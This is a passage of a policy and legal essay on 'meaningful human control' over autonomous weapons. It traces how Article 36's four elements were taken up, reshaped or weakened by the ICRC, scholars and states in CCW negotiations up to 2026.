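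Article 36 could reply that its claim was about the "independent operation" of a technology. Moyes treated an operator's ability to intervene as a limit on how long the weapon operates. On that reading, supervision shortens the independent operation rather than compensating for a long one, so "necessarily" can stand. But an assessor could then no longer measure duration with a clock alone, and would have to know whether the operator was really watching and could have stopped the weapon. Boulanin and colleagues chose "generally", which makes the claim weaker and easier to defend.

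Tight limits do not guarantee control either. Moyes wrote that they "do not, of themselves, ensure adequate information", and a commander may know nothing about a small area if she has never had anyone look at it. He also wanted commanders to understand and control the number of strikes and the force of each one, which the sum leaves out. He thought any numerical limit on these might be arbitrary, and preferred general principles for the time being. In March 2026 the ICRC was still asking states to limit "the duration, scale and geographic scope of operation".

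## Why must there be control over each individual attack?

The four elements must be applied to a defined unit, which determines how large an area a commander must know about and how long that knowledge must hold. Article 36 had used the "individual attack" as its unit since 2013. In April 2016 it gave a legal argument for that choice that does not depend on how well future weapons perform.

### From the treaty to the rule

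Article 36 argued in four steps.

1. The law of armed conflict addresses people. A weapon that fires at the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle does not apply the law. It runs a process, and a commander has to anticipate the results when judging whether an attack is lawful.
2. Additional Protocol I requires judgements from "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Under article 57 they must verify the objective, choose the means and method of attack, and cancel or suspend it in certain circumstances.
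3. These judgements concern a specific objective at a specific time. Article 51 prohibits an attack unless the attacker directs it at a specific military objective. Under article 52, an object qualifies only if attacking it offers a military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A bridge might qualify on Monday and no longer qualify on Friday, after the enemy has withdrawn.
4. A machine therefore may not go from one attack to the next unless a person has made a new legal judgement and has some means of acting on it in time. Nor may a machine set its own military objective.

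Article 36 described programming this judgement into a weapon as "an abrogation of human legal agency", because the rules require a decision in each case.

The third step has good support. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that classing mobile rocket launchers as military objectives does not settle whether the object a sensor has detected is a rocket launcher or a lorry. He cites Dragomir Milošević's appeal before the Yugoslavia tribunal, in which the judges refused to accept the character of whole zones as a defence for attacks inside them and insisted on a case-by-case assessment.

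The inference from the first step to the fourth is weaker. To support the first step, Article 36 quoted Marco Sassòli, a professor of international law, who said in 2014 that "only human beings are addressees of international humanitarian law". But Sassòli does not share Article 36's conclusion. In a passage that Sari quotes, he accepts that planners may be far from the attack in time and place, as long as they define the parameters and make sure the robot has the information to apply them.

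### How one judgement could cover many strikes

Article 36 accepted that an attack may consist of several strikes on several objects, so it worried that control over each attack could be eroded. If a government may call a long mission over a wide area one attack, a single judgement at the start covers every strike, and the machine never counts as going "from one attack to another".

The fighting vehicles from the first section show how this could happen gradually. Ten vehicles in one field could reasonably count as one objective, and the strikes on them as one attack. If the same ten spread out over several valleys, the weapon would work as before, but at some point it would no longer be reasonable to call the vehicles one objective or the strikes one attack.

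Suppose the commander expects nine of the ten strikes to harm no civilians, and the tenth to kill twenty patients in a clinic next to the vehicle. The tenth strike would probably be disproportionate on its own, but a commander who weighed twenty deaths against the destruction of a whole unit might approve all ten. Article 36 said more generally that an operation may look permissible when someone judges it only at the strategic level, even though it contains individual violations.

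Additional Protocol I already forbids some of this merging. Article 51(5)(a) prohibits bombardment that treats several "clearly separated and distinct" military objectives in a town, or a similar concentration of civilians, as one. Article 36's paper does not mention this rule, which would seem to apply if the ten vehicles were in different parts of a town. The rule would not apply in thinly populated valleys, and the protocol does not specify how far apart objectives must be to count as clearly separated.

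Erosion of what "attack" means would also weaken weapon reviews. A reviewing lawyer asks whether soldiers can use a new weapon in lawful attacks, so a weapon that has changed what people mean by an attack would pass more easily. Article 36 used this argument against governments that considered national reviews a sufficient safeguard.

This is all a prediction, and Article 36 named no government that had stretched the word. Some historical evidence counts against the prediction. Sari recounts that when states negotiated the protocol in the 1970s, Switzerland and Austria thought the duties in article 57 could realistically apply only to higher levels of command. Switzerland made a reservation on the point and withdrew it in 2005. Britain's military manual now extends responsibility down to individual soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. So legal judgement has moved closer to the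 individual shot, though with weapons that people aim themselves.

### What counts as one attack?

Under article 49 of Additional Protocol I, any act of violence against the adversary is an attack, even when committed in defence. The definition has no limit in space or time. Article 36 wrote that an attack must have some boundaries "if the law is to function", but could not point to a rule that sets them.

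A weapon might patrol for six hours and strike three vehicles. If each strike counts as an attack, Article 36's rule requires someone to make a new judgement before the second strike and again before the third, whereas it requires no new judgement after launch if the whole patrol counts as one attack.

The ICRC acknowledges that views diverge, but proposes that the weapon carries out an attack each time it selects and engages a specific person or object, and that each attack begins when a human activates the weapon. On this view, the patrol would consist of three attacks that all began at the same moment. The ICRC compares this with the CCW's protocol on mines, under which several rules that usually apply to attacks take effect when someone lays the mine.

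This deals with half of the erosion problem. Every strike has to be lawful on its own, so nobody can excuse the strike on the clinic by pointing to the nine harmless ones. But the commander still makes all three judgements before launch, and by the last strike her information may be almost six hours old. The ICRC requires her to allow for foreseeable changes, and says this is possible only under strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings. It does not require her to check again between strikes, which Article 36's fourth step seems to require.

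Phalanx, the warship gun from the first section, is a hard case for Article 36. If each incoming missile means a new attack, a person must make a new judgement before each burst, and people are too slow for that. If the whole engagement is one attack, the gun can meet the rule, but so can a drone that searches for targets all day, if its owner calls the day one engagement. Article 36 needs a meaning of "attack" that covers the gun's engagement but not the drone's. It could argue that the gun's crew knows a small, simple area for a short time. That distinction is sensible, but it comes from the information element, not from the word "attack".

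Brehm's *Defending the Boundary* (2017), a study for the Geneva Academy, proposes a form of control that depends less on how "attack" is defined. She also calls for human control over "every individual attack" in hostilities, but describes this control as active and constant, meaning continuous or at least frequent and periodic. She adds that people must limit each attack in space and time so that they can notice changes and adjust. Whether six hours of patrol are one attack or three then matters less, because someone has to keep checking either way. An assessor could record the time between checks, although "frequent" would first have to be defined as a number.

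In November 2017, Article 36 warned again that autonomy would encourage broader readings of "attack", citing Brehm's study. The study is not wholly independent support, because Moyes commented on a draft.

### Can a machine do part of the judging?

Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, accepts much of what Article 36 says about specific objectives and uses it to reach a different conclusion. He concentrates on the duty in article 57 to "do everything feasible to verify" that a target is a military objective, which he divides into four tasks:

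- gathering information,
- assessing how reliable it is,
- deciding whether the law classes such a thing as a military objective, and
- confirming that the particular thing about to be hit is the one that all this concerns.

One of Sari's examples is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles over an area, compares radar emissions with a stored library and dives onto a match. If the radar stops emitting, the Harpy breaks off the attack. Before launch, its operators can decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, but they can't confirm that a particular radar is one of them, because nobody has found it yet. Sari concludes that nobody can finish verifying a target when activating such a weapon.

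The same goes for proportionality, since the risk to civilians depends on which radar the Harpy finds. Sari sees three ways to deal with this. The weapon can send its information back to a human, which is slow. It can weigh the harm without a human, which he considers beyond present systems. Or it can break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which makes it much less useful.

Sari then raises a dilemma for the ICRC that also applies to Article 36. If only humans may make legal assessments, and nobody can assess a specific target before the weapon has found it, then no weapon that selects its own targets could be lawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not. Article 36 did not claim it either, and wrote that existing law does not straightforwardly impose "a very narrow constraint" on such weapons. Sari would give up the premise that only humans may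 make the assessments. He argues that Article 57 specifies who bears the duty but not which tools they may use to fulfil it. In his view, a machine may even perform all four tasks if it verifies targets well enough and the military benefit outweighs the likely humanitarian cost.

The dilemma may be weaker than it looks, because Sari himself describes verification as a duty to make an effort, not to guarantee a result. A commander who did everything feasible before launch might have fulfilled that duty even if no human ever looked at the particular radar. The dispute would then be about what was feasible, such as whether she could have kept a link to the weapon or used a weapon that a person aims.

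Some of the disagreement is also about how to describe the machine's role. Article 36 says that the machine runs a process which the commander anticipates, and Sari says that the process carries out part of the commander's duty. Both hold the commander responsible. They disagree in substance about a very reliable weapon that nobody supervises. For Sari, its reliability could be enough, while Article 36 would still want a human judgement about each specific attack.

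Sari's approach is easier to turn into a test, because testers can measure in a laboratory how often a sensor mistakes a lorry for a rocket launcher. Setting the pass mark is difficult. He reports that Norway's manual allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". He doubts that any fixed threshold makes sense, since the certainty needed depends on the military advantage and on the harm a mistake would do.

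### If the law already requires control, why add a rule?

The Netherlands drew a different conclusion from existing law. In a working paper for the Geneva expert group in October 2017, it described meaningful human control as "a standard deriving from existing legislation and practices". According to Article 36, the Netherlands used this description partly to argue that states did not need to write the standard into a specific rule. In April 2019 it still maintained that the targeting process lets humans make the necessary assessments and that existing law is adequate.

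Article 36 could hardly deny that the law already contains such a requirement, because it had derived its own from articles 51, 52 and 57. In a note to its November 2017 paper, it replied that autonomy threatens to erode the understanding of established legal terms, so states should make the principle explicit even if it is already implicit.

That is a fair reason for writing a principle down, but an explicit rule about "individual attacks" would still leave the meaning of "attack" unsettled. A government that calls a day's patrol one attack under the old law could do the same under the new rule. Article 36 expected the elements to prevent this by pushing legal assessments towards shorter times and smaller areas. That works only if the limits of the commander's knowledge set the limits of an attack. Article 36 came close to this in 2017, when it proposed that weapon reviewers ask whether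 area and time are limited enough for a commander to evaluate each use of force. But if the information element determines the size of an attack, a reviewer can't use the attack to work out how much information is enough.

The Netherlands has since changed its position, asking in a submission to the United Nations for a binding instrument to prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international law.

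### Control over what?

Many people who took up the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" left out "over individual attacks". In 2014 UNIDIR titled a passage "Meaningful Human Control over ____?" and offered three ways to fill the blank: weapon systems, the critical functions of autonomous weapons, and individual attacks. UNIDIR thought each could be valid, but that speakers had to say which they meant.

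Some sources continue to refer to control over individual attacks, and others to control over weapon systems. In 2016 Human Rights Watch still wrote of control over individual attacks. The 2019 Dutch statement and *Filling the Empty Box*, a commentary from the European Society of International Law (ESIL), refer to weapon systems that remain under control. According to Sari, states also attach human judgement and control to the systems in the rolling text of June 2026.

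The four elements become easier to satisfy when the object changes:

| Element | Control over an attack | Control over a weapon system |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Predictable in this place, now | Predictable in the conditions it was built for |
| Information | What is in the area during this attack | How the weapon works and where it is suitable |
| Timely action | A judgement about this attack | Possibly only a decision to field the weapon or switch it on |
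| Accountability | For the outcome of this attack | Possibly only for design, approval and general use |

A defence ministry could meet much of the right-hand column with tests, a manual and a training course before anyone has fired the weapon. These are useful, and an outsider could check them more easily than a commander's knowledge of the area under attack, but they would not show that anyone had judged a particular attack.

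Still, one reason to prefer the broader wording is that "attack" is a term from the law of armed conflict, and police or border guards could also use autonomous weapons. Brehm argues that outside the conduct of hostilities, a person must be continuously and personally engaged in every use of force. A requirement for control over "individual attacks", read in its legal sense, would not cover an armed police drone.

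## How did the International Committee of the Red Cross reshape the elements?

The ICRC has traditionally helped prepare new rules of the law of armed conflict, so governments are used to negotiating over its proposals. Between 2016 and 2026 it published several lists of what human control over autonomous weapons requires. The earliest list closely resembles Article 36's four elements. By 2021 the ICRC had turned most of these requirements into limits on the weapon and on how people may use it.

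### A close match in April 2016

The ICRC (2016) dated its paper for the CCW meeting of experts 11 April, the day before Moyes gave his talk there. It named five considerations as avenues for future work:

- how predictable the weapon is in its intended or expected circumstances of use,
- how reliable it is in those circumstances,
- human intervention in its functioning during development, deployment and use,
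- knowledge and accurate information about the weapon's functioning and the context of use, and
- accountability for the weapon's functioning after its use.

The ICRC had a counterpart to each of Article 36's elements, but it did not mention transparency, the outcome the commander wants, or the need for judgement and action to be timely. It also asked for accountability without Article 36's "certain standard".

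The ICRC wrote that these considerations "have been suggested", without saying by whom or crediting Article 36. Its wording is close to Article 36's, but that does not prove the ICRC borrowed it. In March 2016 the ICRC had hosted representatives of 20 states, independent experts and civil society organisations at a meeting in Versoix, Switzerland, and the ideas may have been circulating generally.

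The ICRC was more cautious than Article 36 on whether a person must judge each individual attack. It asked whether programming a weapon and deciding to deploy it could be enough, and left the question open.

Elsewhere in the 2016 paper, the ICRC described how armed forces keep control of autonomous weapons they already have. A missile defence system has a single task and fires mainly at objects. Its users limit the area and time in which it operates by itself, and they can switch it off. Torpedoes that lie in wait underwater for long periods are harder to control because it is difficult to send them an order to stop. The law that the ICRC later proposed included most of these limits.

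### Three "key elements" in 2018 and 2019

In November 2018 the ICRC submitted a working paper, *The Element of Human Control*, to the annual meeting of the CCW's states (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2018 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties*, 2018). In its news release for the meeting, the ICRC asked states what level of human supervision a weapon needs, how predictable and reliable it must be, and what other operational constraints should apply.

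The following March, the ICRC (2019) presented the same three subjects to the Geneva expert group as "key elements" of human control. The title of Article 36's 2016 paper had used almost the same words, but the ICRC's statement does not mention Article 36.

The ICRC removed accountability from the list and moved the user's information into the other elements. Supervision had to cover both the weapon and the target area, so that the operator would understand how the two interact. The operator also needed a link to the weapon and enough time to cancel an attack.

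The ICRC moved the rest of the information element into predictability, which it defined as "knowledge of how it will function in the circumstances of use", including the weapon's effects. Article 36 had treated predictability mainly as a property of the technology and its surroundings, but the ICRC's definition also requires somebody to have the knowledge. An assessor with complete trial results would still have to find out whether anyone had explained them to the commander.

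The ICRC acknowledged that it did not know how to quantify the predictability and reliability that the law requires, and it asked states for their views. It pointed out that nobody can test every input a weapon might receive from its surroundings. Supervision can fail too, because operators may trust the system too much or not know what it is doing when they step in. The ICRC also warned that operational constraints alone would prevent an unacceptable risk of violations only "in the narrowest of circumstances".

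The 2020 study by the Stockholm institute SIPRI and the ICRC was an intermediate step in the move from conditions to limits. Boulanin and colleagues sorted control measures into limits on the weapon's use, control of its environment, and human supervision and intervention. The measures were meant to reduce or compensate for unpredictability, so predictability was not a separate category. They recommended writing new rules mainly as limits. They cited Roff and Moyes in a footnote with ten other documents and thanked Moyes for taking part in their workshop.

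### Bans and limits in 2021

Until 2021, the ICRC had left open whether limits on autonomous weapons should be binding rules, policy standards or shared practices. On 12 May 2021 the ICRC (2021) asked for binding rules. It wanted states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and also those that target people. For all others it recommended

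- limits on the types of target,
- limits on the duration, area and scale of use,
- limits on the situations of use, such as only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, and
- requirements for effective supervision, timely intervention and deactivation.

| Article 36's element | ICRC, April 2016 | ICRC, 2018–2019 | ICRC, May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Predictability and reliability | Predictability and reliability | Ban on unpredictable weapons |
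| Information | Knowledge and accurate information | Part of supervision and predictability | A purpose of the limits on area, duration and scale |
| Timely action | Intervention at every stage | Supervision, with the ability to intervene and deactivate | Effective supervision, timely intervention and deactivation |
| Accountability | For the weapon's functioning after use | Not on the list | Part of the reasoning, but not on the list |

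The ICRC's limits look more like the four factors that Article 36 had presented in Geneva in April 2015 than like the four elements. The limits on duration, area and types of target correspond to three of the factors, and keeping weapons away from civilians reduces the fourth, the number of nearby objects that match the target profile. The limit on scale, meaning the number of strikes, has no counterpart among the factors.

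The ICRC did not credit Article 36 for the limits. It mentioned the organisation only when citing *Targeting People*, a 2019 policy note, as an example of ethical concern in civil society. The ICRC presented the limits as lessons from existing military practice. Article 36 had also studied that practice, so the two could have reached similar lists independently.

### Why limits help a commander

In its 2025 position paper, the ICRC concluded that commanders must assess in advance all possible strikes across the whole area and period in which the weapon is active. Strict limits make this feasible because they reduce the number of possible outcomes. Article 36 had asked whether the commander knows enough, and the ICRC also tried to reduce how much the commander needs to know.

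The limit on types of target works similarly. The ICRC wants autonomous weapons to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A warship's status is much less likely to change between launch and strike than that of a civilian bus that has become a military objective while carrying soldiers, which may regain its protection.

The restriction does not help the weapon recognise its target. The ICRC noted in 2021 that cars and buses might still trigger a weapon meant for military jeeps. That is one reason to combine limits on targets with limits on where people use the weapon.

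Some supporters of autonomous weapons want to judge them by results, and argue that they could comply with the law better than humans do. The ICRC replied in 2021 that this is the wrong comparison, because humans use autonomous weapons too. It said states should compare people who choose a specific target with people who launch a weapon without knowing what it will hit. The ICRC concluded that autonomy makes it harder to anticipate and limit the effects of an attack. This is convincing about foresight, but it does not show that people using autonomous weapons would kill more civilians. A soldier who chooses a specific target can also mistake a lorry for a rocket launcher, and the ICRC offered no figures on how often either group hits the wrong target.

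### The ban on targeting people

The ban on weapons that target people has no counterpart in the four elements. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), which followed a round-table with independent experts, had already suggested that ethical concerns might rule such weapons out. The ICRC's 2021 paper describes their use as "death by algorithm".

The ICRC also argued on legal grounds that no standard target profile could capture the many ways soldiers can surrender or react to a wound, or the many ways civilians can take part in the fighting. A person's legal status may also change between launch and strike.

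The ban does not depend on how much control the user has. It would cover a weapon meant to fire at people even if it operated for only one minute in a small area under constant supervision. The ban is easier to apply than a test of sufficient control because an assessor has to establish only what the weapon targets, but a weapon that complies with the ban may still not be under anyone's control.

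### What became easier to check

Commanders can write limits into orders. For example, a ship's captain can order the crew to keep a missile defence system in automatic mode for no more than twenty minutes, and only against incoming missiles. A weapon reviewer can check beforehand whether the system can keep to these limits, and an investigator can check the ship's records afterwards. An order to "know enough about the surroundings" would be much harder to check.

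The ICRC's 2021 recommendations give no figures for the limits on duration, geographical scope and scale, so an assessor would know what to measure but not what result to accept. In 2019 the ICRC had said that "further clarity would be useful" on the limits of space and time that the law requires.

The limits on targets and situations set a definite threshold if states adopt them in their strictest form, because no civilians may be present. The ICRC has become firmer about this. In 2021 it used "such as" to introduce the absence of civilians as an example of a limit, and in 2025 it wrote "namely". Someone still has to establish that no civilians are there, and keep checking if the weapon operates for hours, so the information element is needed to show that the limit has been met.

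### Accountability and the user's understanding

The ICRC dropped accountability from the list but still cared about it. In 2016 it had argued that there might be no accountability gap as long as a human decides to deploy the weapon. A commander who knowingly deploys a weapon with unpredictable effects might be criminally responsible for resulting violations if the decision was reckless. Programmers might escape liability because they could not know the situations in which others would later use the weapon.

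In 2021 the ICRC gave accountability as one of its reasons for the rules, arguing that it is difficult to hold anyone to account if people cannot explain why a weapon struck a particular person. In its 2025 paper, the ICRC restates that humans remain accountable for their legal judgements, but does not cover the difficulties of holding users to account.

This arrangement makes sense because it avoids the circularity of making accountability an element of control. If the rules require predictable weapons and effective supervision, investigators should find it easier to identify who was at fault. But Article 36 also wanted to hold accountable people such as an intelligence officer who passes on an outdated map. That officer breaks none of the ICRC's limits, even if the map leads to a strike on a hospital.

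The ban on unpredictable weapons now partly covers the user's understanding. The ICRC explained that a weapon must not be opaque to the lawyers who review it or to the people who use it. But the ban does not ensure that a particular user understands a weapon, since it would allow a simple one even if the soldier launching it had never seen the manual. In 2019 the ICRC had said more directly that those who plan or decide on an attack "must understand" the weapon's capabilities and limitations.

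### Back to conditions in 2026

In a paper for governments, the ICRC (2026) claimed that its combination of bans and limits "ensures" that human operators retain control and judgement. This claim is too strong, because limits make control possible, but a commander can comply with every limit and still fail to think about the attack. It also fits poorly with the ICRC's 2019 warning about relying on operational constraints alone, though the proposed bans partly address that warning.

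The ICRC relied less on limits in its comments that August on the Geneva expert group's draft. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep the requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. It also called for testing in realistic and variable environments, and wrote that such requirements are essential to ensuring that human control is "meaningful". The ICRC therefore still wanted conditions on the technology. It wanted states to keep the whole draft, but did not include accountability among the provisions it singled out as essential. The paper does not cite Article 36.

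The ICRC also proposed adding a ban on weapons that target people and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military objectives by nature. Earlier drafts had contained the limit on targets, and the ICRC objected to its removal. The ban would apply "in all circumstances", so it would also cover an armed police drone that targets people, which a rule about individual attacks would not.

At the group's final session, from 31 August to 4 September, the ICRC proposed a change to the paragraph on testing. According to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026), Singapore and Panama supported the proposal, and Mexico accepted the term "representativeness". For the heat-detecting weapon in Moyes's example, trials with armoured vehicles alone would not represent a road that civilian lorries also use.

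On 18 November 2026, during the CCW conference, the ICRC used Article 36's phrase in the title of a statement. In the statement, the ICRC called on states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force", without mentioning individual attacks.

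## Which elements did states accept?

States accepted accountability more readily than Article 36's other three elements. They also accepted limits on a weapon's targets, area and time, but set no figures. Predictability and reliability stayed in the Geneva expert group's draft until the last day of talks in September 2026, when American and Russian diplomats reportedly pushed to delete them. Governments had spent many of the preceding years arguing about which term to use for human control.

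### Rival wordings

By 2017 the Netherlands was using Article 36's phrase "meaningful human control", while the United States had its own, "appropriate levels of human judgment". Britain introduced a third in 2022, when its new policy called it unacceptable for a weapon to identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement".

UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *New UK position on autonomous weapons* welcomed part of this policy. The government had dropped its old definition of autonomy, so it could no longer exempt a drone that fires on anything matching its target profile by calling it "automated". But the campaigners complained that the new phrase "could mean almost anything", because the government had not explained how to assess involvement. The policy also left out duration, area and target profiles. "Involvement" is a weak word, since it could describe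 the role of a lawyer who approved the weapon ten years ago.

By March 2025 the expert group's draft referred to "context-appropriate human control and judgment". According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Australia accepted this as a compromise and called meaningful human control "vague and subject to differing interpretations". Finland preferred Britain's term, "involvement", and thought "context-appropriate" was a necessary caveat if the draft mentioned human control. Sweden thought the compromise covered both meaningful human control and the need to adapt to circumstances. The international coalition Stop Killer Robots still found "meaningful" clearer, but recognised that "appropriate" might be intended to mean the same thing. This fits Article 36's claim in 2016 that changing the adjective would leave the standard just as undefined.

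The order of the words mattered more. South Korea sided with the United States in March 2025 and asked for "control and human judgment". The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, adopted that order in his suggestions for the September 2026 session. The change is small, but "human" no longer clearly describes "control".

Israel wanted this because, as its delegate objected in a United Nations transcript, "human judgment and control" as a single concept invites people to read it as ongoing human control over the weapon. Israel thought that people could exercise judgement through the weapon's design, its operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate it. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that lawful use may require, and that human judgement is what matters. Greece accepted the new order because the draft also explained that humans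 exercise the control.

Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged states to attach "human" to both words, which would have been safer. Israel's list reasonably describes where judgement can occur, but a government could satisfy all of it before anyone knows what is in the target area.

### From the guiding principles to the rolling text

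The expert group's early agreements, eleven guiding principles that states endorsed in 2019, covered accountability well but did not require predictable technology, accurate information or timely judgement. States agreed that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and that armed forces should operate these weapons within a responsible chain of human command. They also kept weapon reviews. On control, they agreed only that "human-machine interaction", which could take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, should ensure compliance with the law.

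The group's 2023 report added limits on targets, duration and geographical scope, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The rolling text was started in 2024 by in den Bosch, who described it as a synthesis of states' proposals.

The *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025, from the expert group (GGE on LAWS), is the fullest public basis for a comparison with Article 36's list. Under its opening definition, a weapon still counts as autonomous if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. States could still argue, as a British minister had in 2013, that setting the parameters provides enough control, but they could not argue that it exempts a weapon from the rules.

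| Clause in December 2025 | Force | Closest element | What Article 36 wanted in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use if the effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited | Prohibition | Technology and information | Predictable, reliable and transparent technology |
| Responsible chain of command, with a human assessing legal obligations | "Should" | Timely action and accountability | A timely judgement about each attack |
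| Effects that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control | "Should" | Information | Accurate information about the surroundings |
| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | "Should" | Information | Enough knowledge of what is inside the limits |
| Timely deactivation, or self-destruction or a similar mechanism, or both | "Should" | Timely action | Potential for timely intervention |
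| Testing, guidance and training, so that people understand the weapon | "Should" | Technology and information | Transparency to the actual users |
| Individual accountability for the use of the weapon | "Must" | Accountability | A "certain standard" that also covers makers and suppliers of information |

As the second column shows, states used firm language for accountability and the general prohibitions but only recommended most of the practical measures for control, which is awkward for Article 36. They also wrote that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" for lawful use, but they did not make any single measure compulsory.

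Delegates disagreed about how binding the measures are. The ICRC told the September session that all of them are necessary for every autonomous weapon, though the details vary. Canada did not regard them as existing obligations or as cumulative. Bangladesh feared that wording such as "can limit" would make essential safeguards optional.

The ICRC also tried to reassure governments by pointing out that the measures set no thresholds, such as a maximum area or time. That may have made the limits easier to accept, but two governments could both accept a limit on duration and apply it very differently, with one allowing ten minutes of operation and the other ten days.

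### Predictable and reliable

The words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" and "explainable" do not appear in the December 2025 text. The chair put them back in 2026, and Stop Killer Robots welcomed their return as central to meaningful human control. In August he removed the qualifier "adequate" because some delegations found it ambiguous. He also extended the predictability requirement to cover the weapon's effects as well as its operation.

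Several governments wanted the qualifier back. Turkey objected that "absolute predictability is not a realistic technical standard for learning systems", according to a United Nations transcript. Another United Nations transcript shows that Australia, Singapore and Britain also asked for "adequately" or "sufficiently". Their concern was reasonable, because a strict reader could take the unqualified word to require perfect predictability, which no complex weapon would achieve. But with the qualifier, somebody must decide how much predictability is adequate, and none of these delegations proposed a figure or a method.

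Russia went further. Its delegate said that even mentioning predictability, traceability and explainability would be a problem without definitions, because the group still did not know exactly what the terms mean or how anyone would apply them in practice. He offered to work on definitions. The United Arab Emirates also saw no agreed technical or legal definition, although it supported an "appropriate level" of predictability and reliability.

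Britain thought delegates were misusing the word "traceable". It usually refers to reconstructing the data and decision logic behind an AI system's output, not to tracing a weapon's action back to an accountable person. Britain suggested keeping only "explainable".

The United States delegate objected to any abstract requirement to understand a weapon system, because "no such norm exists under IHL", the law of armed conflict. As a compromise, the United States proposed testing "to assess the reliability" of these weapons and their use in compliance with the rules on attack. Under that proposal, testers would measure a weapon's reliability, but it would not have to reach any particular level.

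Pakistan gave the best answer to the American argument. The draft required a person to determine from a weapon's anticipated effects that its use would be lawful. This takes predictability, because the person must be able to anticipate how the weapon will behave, and reliability, because the determination is of little use unless the weapon consistently behaves that way. Pakistan added that investigators cannot establish individual accountability without traceability and explainability. It called the four concepts the "load-bearing connection" between control and accountability.

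This is close to Article 36's reasoning in 2016, and it shows why the American objection is only partly right. The law may contain no separate duty to understand a weapon, but commanders must judge the expected effects of an attack, and they need some understanding of the weapon to do that. Pakistan's argument is a weaker answer to Russia, because Pakistan explained what the concepts are for but not how to test them. Ukraine defended the concepts more simply, arguing that any responsible user wants a weapon to be reliable and predictable anyway.

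On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft that added an explanation of what the terms required. South Korea, France and Canada were ready to accept the draft as it stood, according to a United Nations transcript from that day. Switzerland called it the minimum basis for moving forward. In the afternoon, according to a second United Nations transcript, Chile regretted that explainability no longer had the same standing as the other three properties. Norway saw a "razor-thin landing zone" and warned that it would struggle to accept anything weaker.

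### The last day

The text became weaker. On 4 September, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, Reuters, 2026) reported that diplomats doubted states would reach an agreement. That evening the chair suspended the public meeting, stopped the clock and asked states to reconvene in another room.

The Washington Post is the main source for what happened there. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, relays its report that American and Russian diplomats intensively revised the draft during the last 15 hours and deleted the requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. According to Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, they also removed both the consideration of ethics and a human review of AI-identified military targets before a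 strike. Civil society observers had left the room and the cameras were off. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) gives the same account of the human review. All three accounts retell one newspaper report, which relied on three people with knowledge of the talks and on documents the newspaper had seen, so they do not confirm each other. Austria's delegate provided some separate confirmation the following week at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The delegate complained of deleted paragraphs and of "partly fundamental changes" that a few unnamed delegations had made at the last minute.

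The Pentagon's own rules make the American position harder to understand. Tan reports that several provisions of its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons resemble what the diplomats deleted. That suggests the United States did not consider such requirements unworkable and objected mainly to putting them in an international text. But the directive may not reflect current American views, because President Trump ordered an update in June 2026 and the government had not published one by late September.

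States therefore did not keep predictability and reliability, the core of Article 36's technology element, as requirements. They probably did keep a requirement to test, since even the United States had proposed a version of it. But requiring tests without requiring a particular result is much weaker, because a state could test a weapon, find that it behaves erratically and still comply with the clause.

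### What a user must know

States weakened the information element less obviously. The December 2025 wording required them to ensure that a weapon's capabilities and limitations "are understood". On 3 September the chair changed this to require only that people *can* understand the weapon, explaining that understanding is difficult to ensure. The United States had also proposed this wording. When the chair presented the adopted report to the preparatory meeting, he again said that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons "can be understood".

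Under the new wording, a state could comply by supplying a clear manual, even if the commander who launches the weapon has never read it. Article 36 wanted the commander to have the information. The draft did call for guidance and training, and the manual and training records could still be checked, but they would not show what a particular commander knows.

The December text covered the surroundings in less detail than the weapon. No clause required commanders to know which civilians or civilian objects were in the area. That requirement was only implicit, because people cannot anticipate the effects of an attack without some idea of who is nearby. Singapore insisted on keeping the word "anticipated" because, under the law, commanders are judged by what they could expect and do not have to predict perfectly. That is a fair reading of the law, but it makes the quality of a commander's information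 more important, since a commander who knows little about the area can foresee few of an attack's effects.

The limits on targets, duration and area partly compensate for this by reducing what a commander has to know. They were probably still in the text after the last day. States had agreed on similar language in 2023, the chair still described measures of control in the adopted report, and the press did not mention their removal. It is less certain whether the limit on the number of engagements was kept. The chair had left it out of his August suggestions, and Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked him to restore it. The ICRC thought it gave concrete guidance on what the "scale" of an operation means.

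### Judgement and intervention

Under the December text, a human would assess legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of the functions that identify, select and engage targets. States did not say when this assessment had to happen or whether each attack needed a new one, so they had already left out the "timely" part of Article 36's third element.

The press accounts of a deleted "human review" of targets probably describe a later version of this clause. The deleted text more likely required a human legal assessment of what the weapon would do than a person's approval of each target. The group defined autonomous weapons as ones that engage targets without an operator's intervention, so requiring approval would have banned the weapons the draft was supposed to regulate. Losing the legal assessment is still serious for Article 36, which based its whole argument about individual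 attacks on such judgements.

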